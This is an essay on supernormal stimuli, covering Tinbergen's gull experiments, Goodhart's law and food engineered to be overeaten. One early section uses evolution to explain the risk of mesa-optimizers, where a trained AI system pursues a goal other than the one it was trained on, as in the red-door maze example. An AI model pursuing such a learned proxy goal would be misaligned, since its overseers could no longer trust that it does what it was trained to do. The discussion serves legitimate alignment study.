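# Supernormal Stimuli and the Commercial Exploitation of Evolved Human Drives

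## What supernormal stimuli are and why AI researchers argue about them

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is a stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. Niko Tinbergen, a biologist who studied animal behaviour, coined the term. He offered dummy eggs to small songbirds whose own eggs are pale blue with grey dapples. The birds preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off. A preference for bigger and bluer eggs does the birds no harm in the wild, where there are no dummy eggs.

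Writers on human behaviour have since applied the idea to sweets, pornography, retouched faces in advertisements and video games. AI researchers took an interest because humans are the only known case in which a blind process of selection produced a general intelligence, and that intelligence mostly pursues things other than what the process selected for. Some researchers see this as a warning about training AI systems, while others think the comparison teaches little. They disagree partly about why people depart from what evolution favoured. The reason may simply be that their environment changed, or it may be that others who stood to gain searched for stimuli that people find hard to resist.

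### Why evolution left people with drives

Biologists usually summarize what natural selection favours as inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. *An Introduction to The Evolution of Mind* traces the idea to W. D. Hamilton's work of 1964. An aunt who helps raise her nephews can do well by this measure without having a child of her own.

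Hardly anyone pursues reproductive fitness as a goal in itself. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight imagines asking a friend why she bought a grapefruit or started a weekly board game night. She would mention hunger or fun, not her genes. The essay gives sperm donation as a starker example. A man who wanted as many copies of his genes as possible would give up friends, career and romance to donate full-time. One Dutch donor may have 1,000 biological children, but very few men try to match him.

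People instead pursue proxies. A proxy is a measurable or perceptible sign that a system pursues in place of what it used to indicate. Sweetness indicated calories, approval indicated a secure place in the group, and certain features of face and body indicated a fertile mate.

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), explains how selection produces such an arrangement. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar. Ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and had children, and after many generations everybody carried the gene. The result is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes an animal want more of what it has just eaten. Nothing in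 the sensor refers to health or grandchildren. Yudkowsky compares it to a toaster, which does not redesign itself when somebody tries to fit in a whole loaf.

Taste buds do not track fitness. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* notes that if they did, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Selection cannot adjust taste to each person's situation, because it acts over generations, spreading or eliminating genes according to their average effects. To aim at fitness directly, a creature would also have needed to know what genes are and to predict its descendants, whereas it can taste sweetness within a second.

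Simple animals follow fixed rules, such as growing towards the light. More complicated ones have drives, such as hunger and lust, and work out for themselves how to satisfy them. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a hungry person opening a fridge and taking out a slice of Swiss cheese, which no gene encodes. This flexibility is the great advantage of drives, but it also means that animals use their ingenuity to satisfy a drive even when doing so no longer brings the results it used to.

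Organisms can be said to maximize fitness, as well as their ancestral expectations allow, by executing adaptations, so one could object that the contrast between the two is false. This seems right as an account of where drives came from, but it is much less useful for predicting what a person will do with a chocolate bar, which requires knowing what the drive responds to today.

### The analogy with training an AI

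Engineers choose a score for a modern AI system, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well, so nobody writes its behaviour line by line. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when this search produces a system that itself searches, weighing plans against a goal of its own. They call the outer process the base optimizer and the system it produces a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They illustrate this with evolution, which selected for fitness and produced brains that pursue their own goals. A couple who decide against having children may be pursuing their goals very competently while scoring badly on fitness. Training an AI on one goal may likewise produce a system that pursues a different one.

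Their toy example shows why people might not notice in time. An agent learns to run mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores, so training cannot distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might find the door, or it might run expertly to the red objects.

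Hubinger and colleagues rely little on the biology. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Others rely on it more. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily until technology supplied Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail to carry over in a similar way. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims that are often confused. The first is that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things, which ought to be uncontroversial. The second, much stronger claim is that the future would turn out badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness. Critics of the analogy, like the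 optimist in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, answer that AI training supplies far denser feedback than evolution did.

### Novelty and exploitation as rival explanations

Yudkowsky's 2007 writings give two different accounts of what went wrong with human appetites. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* attributes the problem to the passage of time. Taste buds are the same as they were fifty thousand years ago, when sugar and fat were scarce, but the environment has changed, and overeating has been a problem too briefly for selection to respond. Yudkowsky writes that a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. This is wrong for the ingredients taken individually, since wild honey has more sugar and bone marrow has more fat, but the combination at that strength has no obvious precedent.

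*Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, which he had published eight months earlier, is about sellers. It opens with people who died after playing online games for days without rest. Yudkowsky attributes such absorbing products to competition. Each seller has an incentive to make its product "5% more tempting" than the leading rival's, even after the product has outdone everything in nature and begun to harm the buyer. Tastiness used to be a sign of healthy food. Sellers can now perfect the taste, but they have no equally powerful incentive to make the food healthy, because nobody can taste healthfulness.

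He considers one limit on this process. Players who lose their jobs cannot pay a subscription, so a publisher might prefer a game that is fun for most people and ruinous for few. But publishers compete with each other, and a game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. (These figures are illustrative, and the post gives no sales data.) A commenter on the post suggested another limit, saying they had never bought *World of Warcraft* because they strongly suspected they would become addicted to it. If enough susceptible people do the same, games that are too addictive will lose sales.

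The two accounts can be stated as hypotheses about why people act in ways that don't serve their evolutionary fitness. The novelty hypothesis attributes this to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was shaped on and those it later meets. In a novelty-driven failure, a proxy goes wrong because circumstances changed, without anyone searching for the fault. The exploitation hypothesis attributes it to another optimizer, meaning any process that searches among options and keeps those that score higher on some measure. Breeders, firms, algorithms and natural selection are all optimizers in this broad sense. In an exploitation-driven failure, an optimizer gains from the response and searches for what triggers it.

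If novelty is the main cause, people should be led astray about as easily by things nobody profits from, and the problems should appear when circumstances change and then level off. If the main cause is exploitation, failures should cluster where somebody earns money or attention from them, and the products should keep getting more potent. The search for more potent versions should also have left evidence, such as test kitchens, trial audiences and records of which version sold best. The difference matters to AI developers because unfamiliar situations call for broader training and testing, but a system whose weaknesses are profitable will face inputs that people chose because they exploit those weaknesses.

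Some cases will be hard to classify. A seller who exploits an old response usually uses materials our ancestors never met, so exploitation tends to bring novelty with it. Even the post on taste buds mentions "constant bombardment by advertisements" right after cheap chocolate. People also search for their own ways to satisfy a drive without its old consequences, as when a home cook doubles the sugar in a cake or a couple uses contraception, and no rival needs to gain from it. dynomight thinks human intelligence is a significant part of why evolution's proxies failed, since a creature that can plan can find ways around them. Cases where people do the searching themselves fit neither hypothesis comfortably.

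### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The general problem with proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands on Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) and distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It uses G for the true goal and M for the metric, or proxy, by which somebody selects. For food, G could be nourishment and M tastiness.

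**Regressional** failure comes from imprecision. Suppose M equals G plus random noise. Choosing the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high noise, so G tends to fall short of M. If G and the noise are independent, vary equally and follow bell curves around zero, a food two units above average in taste will be, on average, only one unit above average in nourishment. A forager who always takes the sweetest fruit eats well, but less well than they would expect from its sweetness. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as apparently the easiest form to beat, since a Bayesian estimate can correct for the noise, though the shortfall remains as long as the measure is inexact.

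**Extremal** failure happens when selection pushes M into a range where the old relation no longer holds. In the simplest version, G equals M plus one constant up to some threshold, and M plus a different, perhaps much lower, constant beyond it. In Garrabrant's example, sugar correlated with nutrition and survival where it was scarce, but people who then sought it out got far too much and became less healthy.

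**Causal** failure arises when somebody produces the sign without the thing it usually indicates. Ripe fruit is sweet because it contains sugar, but a manufacturer can sweeten a diet drink with sucralose, and that sweetness doesn't indicate how much energy the drink contains. Similarly, a teacher who changes the test scores raises M without teaching anybody anything. The sign doesn't have to be extreme, since sucralose makes sweetness just as unreliable a guide to energy in a faintly sweet drink as in a very sweet one.

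**Adversarial** failure requires a second party with a different goal. Suppose taste (M) is nourishment (G) plus X, where X is everything that makes food tastier without making it more nourishing. A snack maker paid by the packet has a strong reason to increase X but little reason to increase G, so it tests recipes until tasters reach for another handful. The eater still chooses by taste, but that choice now serves the snack maker.

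Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss novelty and exploitation, but their categories divide fairly well between the two hypotheses. Extremal and causal failures fit the novelty hypothesis because both can happen without an adversary. A new environment contains sweeter things than the old one did, or new ways of making things sweet, and sweetness becomes a misleading proxy for nutrition. Adversarial failure is what the exploitation hypothesis describes. Regressional failure fits neither, because even in the Stone Age the sweetest fruit tended to be slightly less nutritious than its sweetness suggested.

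The hypotheses are hard to tell apart because adversaries work through the other mechanisms. A candy bar looks like an extremal failure to somebody who reads the ingredients, and like an adversarial one to somebody who knows how the recipe was developed. Deciding which hypothesis is right therefore requires knowing the product's history, including who did the searching, what they measured, and who gained, as well as its composition. The borrowing from economics is also a little loose, since Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect in terms of a goal that the optimizer intends, and natural selection has no intentions.

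### Wanting, liking and addiction

An animal or person can respond strongly to something without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. He could study the two separately in rats because they, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. These reactions indicate pleasure regardless of how hard a rat works for its food. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and would starve next to it, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths. Extra dopamine makes rats pursue a treat harder without any sign that they enjoy it more. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson proposed that repeated use of addictive drugs similarly increases people's wanting while their liking stays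 the same or fades.

Sales, clicks and hours watched are closer to measures of how much people want a product than of how much they enjoy it. A firm that uses those numbers to develop a product could end up with one that people want more every year but enjoy no more than before, and the firm could not tell this from the numbers.

Clinicians require much more than strong wanting to call something an addiction. In a behavioural addiction, a person loses control over an activity that doesn't involve a drug, and this continues despite serious harm. The usual criteria come from two manuals. In DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, gambling disorder is the only fully recognised behavioural addiction, and clinicians diagnose it by counting symptoms. Some symptoms have counterparts in drug addiction, such as needing to bet larger sums for the same excitement (tolerance) and growing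 restless when trying to stop (withdrawal). Others are failed attempts to cut down, preoccupation with gambling, gambling to escape distress, chasing losses, lying about gambling, putting a job or relationship at risk, and relying on other people for money.

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, recognizes gaming disorder as well as gambling disorder and has a shorter test. A person must have impaired control over the activity, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily duties, and continue or escalate it despite negative consequences, to the point of marked distress or impairment. ICD-11 does not require tolerance or withdrawal, and neither manual requires a particular number of hours. Somebody who plays every evening but holds down a job and can put the game away when a child needs attention does not have a disorder by these criteria, however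 potent the game is.

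## Dummy beaks, giant eggs and cuckoo chicks

Early work on supernormal stimuli was part of a wider study of what triggers unlearned behaviour in animals. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that animals react to only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. A European robin defending his territory will attack a loose tuft of red feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is still brown. Male sticklebacks, small fish with red bellies in the breeding season, attacked crude models painted red underneath far more fiercely than lifelike ones without the red. Poor senses don't explain this, since a hen will ignore a chick she can see struggling under a glass dome but run to one she can only hear calling in distress behind a screen.

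Almost any red thing that swims into a stickleback's territory is a rival, so treating red as the sign of a rival rarely misleads him. Fakes can still fool him, however, and the effects of different cues add up. Male grayling butterflies, for example, chase passing females, and an experimenter with a pale, gliding model can get more chases by either painting it dark or making it flutter. An object with more of these cues than any living animal might therefore draw a stronger response.

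### The red spot on the gull's bill

A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent brings up food. In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one natural and one with the patch painted yellow. Two chicks from one nest pecked 66 times at the natural head and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen wanted other colours tested too, so his team used cardboard heads with yellow bills and varied the colour and position of the patch.

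In Tinbergen's original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though textbooks often report that they preferred red. Tinbergen attributed this result to a flaw in his procedure, since his team had shown the chicks the red-patched head more often than any other, and he later adjusted his figures. He also came to describe an experiment he never carried out, in which the chicks saw every head equally often. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had left his data sheets and models, traced these changes across the retellings in a 2009 essay, according to his former doctoral student Machteld (2013). A news report in *Nature*, quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story".

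Ten Cate's students suggested repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues did so in two ways, using replicas of the old models. They first showed the head with the red patch more often than the other heads, as Tinbergen had done, and red again did not come first, because the chicks lost interest in the head they saw most. When the team showed every head equally often, red came first and the other heads kept their order. Tinbergen's correction, which he had not tested by experiment, was about right.

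The textbook claim about red therefore holds up, though textbooks misdescribe how Tinbergen established it. The replication also does not settle whether chicks prefer a stimulus unlike anything found on a real gull's face.

### The red rod

In 1950, Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck reported on tests in which they showed newly hatched gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The strongest stimulus, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, hardly looked like a gull.

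They did not test the effect statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) did so in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. The species is a close relative of the herring gull, and the chicks had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. In one experiment, 31 chicks, about a day old on average, gave the rod 21.7 pecks in thirty seconds and a cardboard gull's head 17.1, so the rod received 27% more. In another, 22 chicks gave the rod 20.9 pecks and the head 10.4, a twofold difference.

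Ross-Smith also gave the ordinary head one feature of the rod at a time. A thinner bill made no difference (10.5 pecks) and a longer one hardly any (11.1). A red bill raised the count to 13.9 and white stripes to 17.1, though only the stripes had a statistically reliable effect. The four increases sum to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5 that separated the ordinary head from the complete rod, so the effects of the cues did seem to be additive.

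In a further run, most of the models had three of the rod's four features, and the rod's advantage over the ordinary head disappeared (22.0 against 20.1, a difference that chance could explain). Chicks pecked at the same ordinary head about twice as often as before, perhaps because so many exciting models in a row had roused them. The supernormal effect is real in these gulls, but its size depends heavily on what else the chick has been looking at.

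Studies of other species give mixed support. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* reported that a standard bill drew reliably more pecks than a rounded or short one, but not reliably more than a long, thin one. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) describes chicks that pecked more at a black-tipped beak, like their parents' in winter, than at a plain red one, like their parents' in the breeding season.

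Nobody is sure why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of a head, which drew no more pecks than the side view. Chicks of some species with no red patch also have supernormal pecking responses, which counts against the same theory. She found some evidence that chicks instead take the rod for food, since worms, insect larvae and small fish can be long, reddish and ringed. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peep at model heads but peck at rods in near silence, as if they did not see the rod as a parent. She could not rule out that the preference is just a by-product of how a chick's nervous system works.

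If the food explanation is right, the most famous supernormal stimulus is more like an exaggerated worm than an exaggerated beak. Anyone who attributes a product's appeal to one particular drive could similarly have identified the wrong drive.

### Painted and oversized eggs

In an experiment that Tinbergen and a colleague published in 1937, herring gulls sat on blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily. Shape mattered but colour hardly did, except that gulls throw red objects out of the nest, for reasons Tinbergen could not explain. A gull with a red wooden egg of normal size and shape kept starting to sit down and then stopping to peck at the egg. If it did manage to sit, it settled, because it could now feel the egg and no longer responded to the colour.

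His pupil Gerard Baerends took this much further with Rudolf Drent. According to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999), their group worked on herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, offering the birds pairs of dummy eggs and recording their choices. According to the University of Groningen, Baerends and his students placed about two hundred painted fakes, as well as glass, square and giant eggs, in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Shape and size were the features that mattered, and no gull tried to retrieve a flat egg from beside the nest.

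Accounts of the colour results differ. The university says colour does not interest the gulls, but Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes and colours. Perhaps colour has a small effect that shows up only over a long series of paired choices.

### Why exaggeration works

A wild gull could easily waste time brooding something too small, such as a pebble or an egg that would never hatch. But there were no eggs twice the normal size, so selection could act against a preference for small eggs but not against a preference for huge ones. A crude rule such as "the bigger the better" would therefore have worked as well as an exact one. A preference that keeps rising beyond the natural range is called open-ended.

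Individual animals can learn a similar bias, which psychologists call peak shift. Experimenters reward an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to another on the same scale, such as a different wavelength of light. The animal then responds most strongly to a new stimulus that lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

Two overlapping curves are enough to produce the effect. Suppose an animal gets food for choosing objects of size 10 and nothing for choosing size 8. Reward builds up a tendency to respond (excitation) that follows a bell curve centred on 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Lack of reward builds up an inhibition that follows a bell curve of the same width, centred on 8 and half as high. The net response at size *x* is then

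R(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − ½ exp(−(*x* − 8)²/8)

| Size | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 10.6 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 12 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

The response peaks near 10.6, where it is about 6% stronger than at 10, the size that earned the food. The excitation curve is a bell curve, almost flat at its top, so a small increase from 10 reduces excitation only slightly. The inhibition curve is steepest at 10, so the same increase reduces inhibition considerably. If the inhibition curve were as tall as the excitation curve, the peak would move further, to about 11.1.

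This mechanism predicts fairly modest exaggeration, since the response is already weaker at size 12 than at size 10. Responses to the rods had a similar limit. In Ross-Smith's tests, the chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick (18.6 pecks) and less at rods of 12 millimetres (15.7) or 1 millimetre (13.3). An open-ended preference also requires that neither learning nor natural selection has ever discouraged the animal from responding to more extreme stimuli.

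Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist, whose work Ross-Smith discusses, regard inherited supernormal responses and learned peak shift as essentially one phenomenon. On this view, natural selection produces over many generations the same kind of bias that training produces in an individual animal. But peak shift only exaggerates features to which the animal already responds, so it does not easily explain a response to white rings, which no herring gull has on its bill. Enquist's earlier work with Anthony Arak may explain such cases. A nervous system adapted to the few stimuli that an animal's ancestors met will also respond in some way to everything else, and by chance some of those responses will be stronger, though the preference stays hidden until the animal meets the right object.

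### Beer bottles and cuckoos

Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, like the females, but much larger. This is a clear case of a novelty-driven failure, because nobody had designed the bottles to attract beetles. The brewer gained nothing when they did, so their attractiveness to beetles would not lead to bottles that attracted more.

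The common cuckoo does gain from the response it exploits. It lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the owners to raise the chicks. Ross-Smith describes the chick's big, colourful mouth and intense begging calls as more stimulating than those of the hosts' own young, though she also cites contrary evidence from one study. Chicks that begged more effectively would have got more food and left more descendants, so selection could have produced these signals without any cuckoo understanding their effect.

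Suitors can exploit a mate's senses in a similar way. Biologists call a courtship signal a sensory trap if it works by imitating something, such as food, that the other sex already responds to for a different reason. Females of several fish species prefer red mates, even in some species whose males are not red, probably because red indicates nutritious food. Male bowerbirds often decorate the structures where they court females with objects the colour of their food. Some preferences seem to be older than the signals that exploit them. Males of one Central American frog species add a suffix to their mating call, and females of a related species prefer calls with the suffix although their own males never produce it.

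A sensory trap can come to benefit the animal that falls for it. If a male bowerbird must be healthy to build an impressive bower, a female first attracted by the colour of food may end up with a better father for her young. Selection will then favour her preference, and the bower that exploited her response to food becomes a useful signal of the male's health.

Gull parents could exploit their chicks too, yet no gull has evolved a bill with white rings. Ross-Smith suggests that a bill which excited chicks too much would waste their energy and distract them from the food. A parent loses a descendant if its chick starves, whereas a cuckoo loses no descendants when the hosts' own young starve. Pigment may also limit the signal. The red patch seems to depend on carotenoids, which gulls have to get from their diet, so a badly fed bird cannot easily grow an impressive one. Adults respond to the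 patch as well. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged it on one member of each pair of yellow-legged gulls, and the partners doubled their feeding effort.

Hosts evolve defences against cuckoos, with very uneven success. Reed warblers throw out many eggs that look different from their own, and the cuckoos that specialize in reed warblers have evolved eggs that look similar. Dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like theirs, possibly because cuckoos have not been exploiting them for long. Defences are much weaker once the egg has hatched. Hosts of the common cuckoo very rarely reject the chick, even when it is several times their size, although some Australian fairy-wrens do abandon nests that contain a young bronze-cuckoo.

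Birds that can spot a slightly odd egg will still feed an enormous cuckoo chick. One explanation is that to reject a chick, parents would first have to learn what their own chicks look like. The young cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, so the parents have no chick of their own to compare it with. A pair with a cuckoo in their first brood might learn to recognize it as their own and then reject their real young for the rest of their lives. Accepting every chick may therefore be safer. If so, a defence can fail to evolve even against very harmful exploitation, because the defence would do more harm than the exploitation does.

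### From gulls to people

Tinbergen limited his conclusions to unlearned behaviour. He thought that learned responses mostly depend on the whole situation, down to minor details. A study of cichlid fish partly supports this. Males raised alone would court even a silvery ball, while males raised among other fish courted only live females. Experience made males more selective in courtship but not in fighting, as both groups attacked crude dummies. Familiarity with a particular individual can also prevent mistakes. A male shell parakeet attacks a strange female with the skin above her beak painted blue like a male's, but he recognises his own mate by her voice whatever colour she is.

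Gull chicks' responses also change quickly. Among the chicks that Ross-Smith took from nests, heavier and presumably older ones pecked less at flat cardboard heads and more at realistic ones. To compare the rod with model heads, she used chicks less than two days old that had never met a parent, and counted their pecks over thirty seconds. By contrast, people eating a chocolate bar have years of experience with food, and can often say what is in the bar and how they will feel an hour later.

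Learning is not reliable protection, though, because peak shift itself results from learning. Somebody who has learned to prefer a sweet drink to a less sweet one may like an even sweeter one best. Ross-Smith also cites evidence that people prefer exaggerated versions of certain physical features. The animal studies make it plausible that human drives have similar weak points, but only studies of people can show how strong the effects are in adults and how long they last.

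People can also want not to respond, and act on that wish in advance. Somebody trying to eat less, for example, can give the biscuits away in the morning. The gull with the red egg also had conflicting drives, but it could only keep sitting down and pecking until one prevailed. Experiments on gulls therefore cannot show how often planning ahead works for people.

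## Food engineered to be overeaten

A food company can test recipes on people much as Tinbergen's team tested cardboard heads on gull chicks. It changes a feature and compares people's response with their response to the previous version. It can then sell the more successful version and use it as the starting point for the next round of tests.

Researchers use two overlapping terms for the foods that worry them. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations made mostly from extracted or synthesized ingredients, usually with additives. They are the last of four groups in NOVA, which classifies foods by how they are made. The other three are unprocessed or minimally processed foods, culinary ingredients such as oil, and processed foods (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019, *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*). Hyperpalatable food, a newer term, means any food whose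 combination of fat, sugar, salt or starch passes certain thresholds, whether it was made in a factory or a home kitchen.

### Finding the bliss point

Howard Moskowitz, an American psychologist who became a consultant to food companies, popularized the term "bliss point" for the amount of an ingredient at which people like a product best. Most people like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a point, and then like it less. Finding the peak for one ingredient is easy, but most products contain several, and the best amount of sugar may depend on the amount of fat. So Moskowitz varied the ingredients together. In his method, tasters rate many versions of the product, a statistician fits a curved surface to their ratings (a response surface), and the developer picks the recipe with the highest predicted rating.

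Suppose a developer is working on a biscuit. Let *s* and *f* be the number of steps by which sugar and fat exceed the starting recipe, and suppose that average liking, out of 100, follows this purely illustrative formula:

L = 60 + 4*s* + 4*f* − *s*² − *f*² + *sf*

Two extra steps of sugar alone raise liking from 60 to 64, and so do two extra steps of fat alone. Both together raise it to 72, because the last term adds 4 points for the combination. Liking peaks at 76 with four extra steps of each, then falls back to 72 at six, because the biscuit is too rich. A developer who found the best sugar level first, and then adjusted the fat without returning to the sugar, would stop at 73.

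Real ingredients seem to interact this way. *Hyper-Palatable Foods* (Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan, 2019) cites small experiments in which combining fat with salt made people eat up to 30% more. It also cites a brain-imaging study in which foods with both fat and carbohydrate activated reward circuits by more than the sum of the two nutrients' separate effects.

People may like the first bite of a food and still not finish the packet, because a food becomes less pleasant as they eat it. This effect, called sensory-specific satiety, helps to end meals and explains why somebody who cannot face more stew may still want pudding. Fazzino and colleagues suspect that foods with several rewarding ingredients and little fibre weaken it. In one experiment, for example, white bread produced less of it than wholewheat bread did. Companies that sell large packets have a reason to prefer flavours that people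 don't tire of.

Texture and energy density (calories per gram) also affect intake, without necessarily making food taste better. People can eat soft food quickly, before their bodies have registered how much they have had. They are also poor at noticing changes in energy density, so when it rises, they tend to eat a similar amount of food and take in more calories.

### A definition with numbers

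Until 2019, scientists who studied palatable food mostly defined it with words such as "sweets" or "fast food". Fazzino and colleagues wanted a definition that anyone could apply using a food label. They screened 2,963 studies, kept 14 that described such foods, and extracted 75 solid items. They calculated each item's nutrients, looked for clusters, and used the lowest values in each cluster as thresholds.

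| Type | First threshold | Second threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and salt | More than 25% of calories from fat | At least 0.30% sodium by weight | Bacon, hot dogs, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar | Cake, ice cream, brownies |
| Starch and salt | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, leaving out sugar and fibre | At least 0.20% sodium by weight | Crackers, pretzels, popcorn |

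A hypothetical 30-gram packet of salted crisps contains 160 kcal, 10 g of fat, 16 g of carbohydrate (including 1 g of sugar and 1 g of fibre) and 170 mg of sodium. A gram of fat has 9 kcal, so fat supplies 90 of the 160 kcal, or 56%. Sodium makes up 0.57% of the weight, so the crisps meet both thresholds of the fat-and-salt test. They fail the other two tests because only 2.5% of their calories come from sugar and 35% from starch, so without the salt they would not be hyperpalatable.

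By these criteria, 62% of the 7,757 solid foods in a US government database were hyperpalatable, including four in five of those labelled as reduced in fat or calories. Preparation often mattered more than the main ingredient. Fresh fruit, raw meat and raw fish never qualified, but carrots glazed with sugar and cooked in butter did, so a cook with no commercial motive can easily make hyperpalatable food.

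An important weakness of the thresholds is that they come from foods other researchers had already called palatable, rather than from measurements of how much people ate. They also leave out drinks, and jam, gummy bears and hard candy don't fit any of the three types. Many products are well above the thresholds, though. Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025), in *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, analysed 314,229 items from 17 countries and found that hyperpalatable ones exceeded the thresholds by 70 to 229%.

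The hyperpalatable and ultra-processed categories overlap but are not identical. In a UK sample of 2,665 foods and drinks, *Nutrients or processing?* classes 46.8% as hyperpalatable, and about four-fifths of those as ultra-processed. This overlap makes it hard to tell from ordinary diets whether people overeat because of the recipe or because of something else about industrial food.

### Feeding people for weeks at a time

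Surveys on ultra-processed food are hard to interpret because people who eat a lot of it differ from other people in many ways. The best evidence comes from trials in which researchers supply all the food. Hall and colleagues ran the first well-known one at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ten men and ten women lived in a hospital ward for 28 days, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much as they liked. Both diets offered similar amounts of calories, carbohydrate, fat, sodium and fibre.

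Participants ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the comparison diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

Participants rated the ultra-processed meals about 5 points more pleasant on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of twenty. This would be surprising if the main problem were that the food tastes too good. It fits the distinction between wanting and liking from the first section, although the participants did not report more hunger either.

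Two weeks is too short to show whether the effect would last. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, though in the second week it was still 459 kcal higher than on the unprocessed diet. The menu mattered too. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, eating meals served only on those days. There they ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 kcal).

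Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) tested a healthier kind of ultra-processed diet in the UPDATE trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. Their 55 participants, nearly all women, worked at a London hospital and were overweight or obese. Each was assigned eight weeks of minimally processed food and eight weeks of ultra-processed food at home, with a four-week break between. Both diets followed the British government's advice on nutrients, fruit and vegetables, and participants could again eat as much as they wanted.

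Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The difference of about one percentage point was statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 1.87. Changes in body composition implied a gap between the diets of roughly 170 kcal a day, about a third of the gap in the hospital trial. Participants also reported better control over their cravings after the minimally processed diet, even though they had lost more weight on it.

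However, participants rated the minimally processed diet as less flavourful and less convenient, and ten withdrew while on it, whereas nobody withdrew while on the ultra-processed diet. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, complains that commentators have neglected this result. He also objects to describing the ultra-processed diet as causing "excess consumption" when the people on it lost weight. Both criticisms seem fair, because a diet that people abandon will not help them for long, and UPDATE shows that people can lose weight on some ultra-processed diets.

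Other trials point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Louie describes one in which nine Japanese men ate about 813 kcal more a day on an ultra-processed diet, which also had much less fibre. Down To Earth's *Eating less ultraprocessed food supports healthier ageing, new research shows* describes another, in which older Americans ate less and lost weight on two diets low in ultra-processed food. The trial compared these with their usual diets, so some of the change may have come from researchers preparing and portioning every meal. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* counts nine trials in all and finds them too different, and too often flawed, to be worth combining into one estimate.

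### Calories per minute

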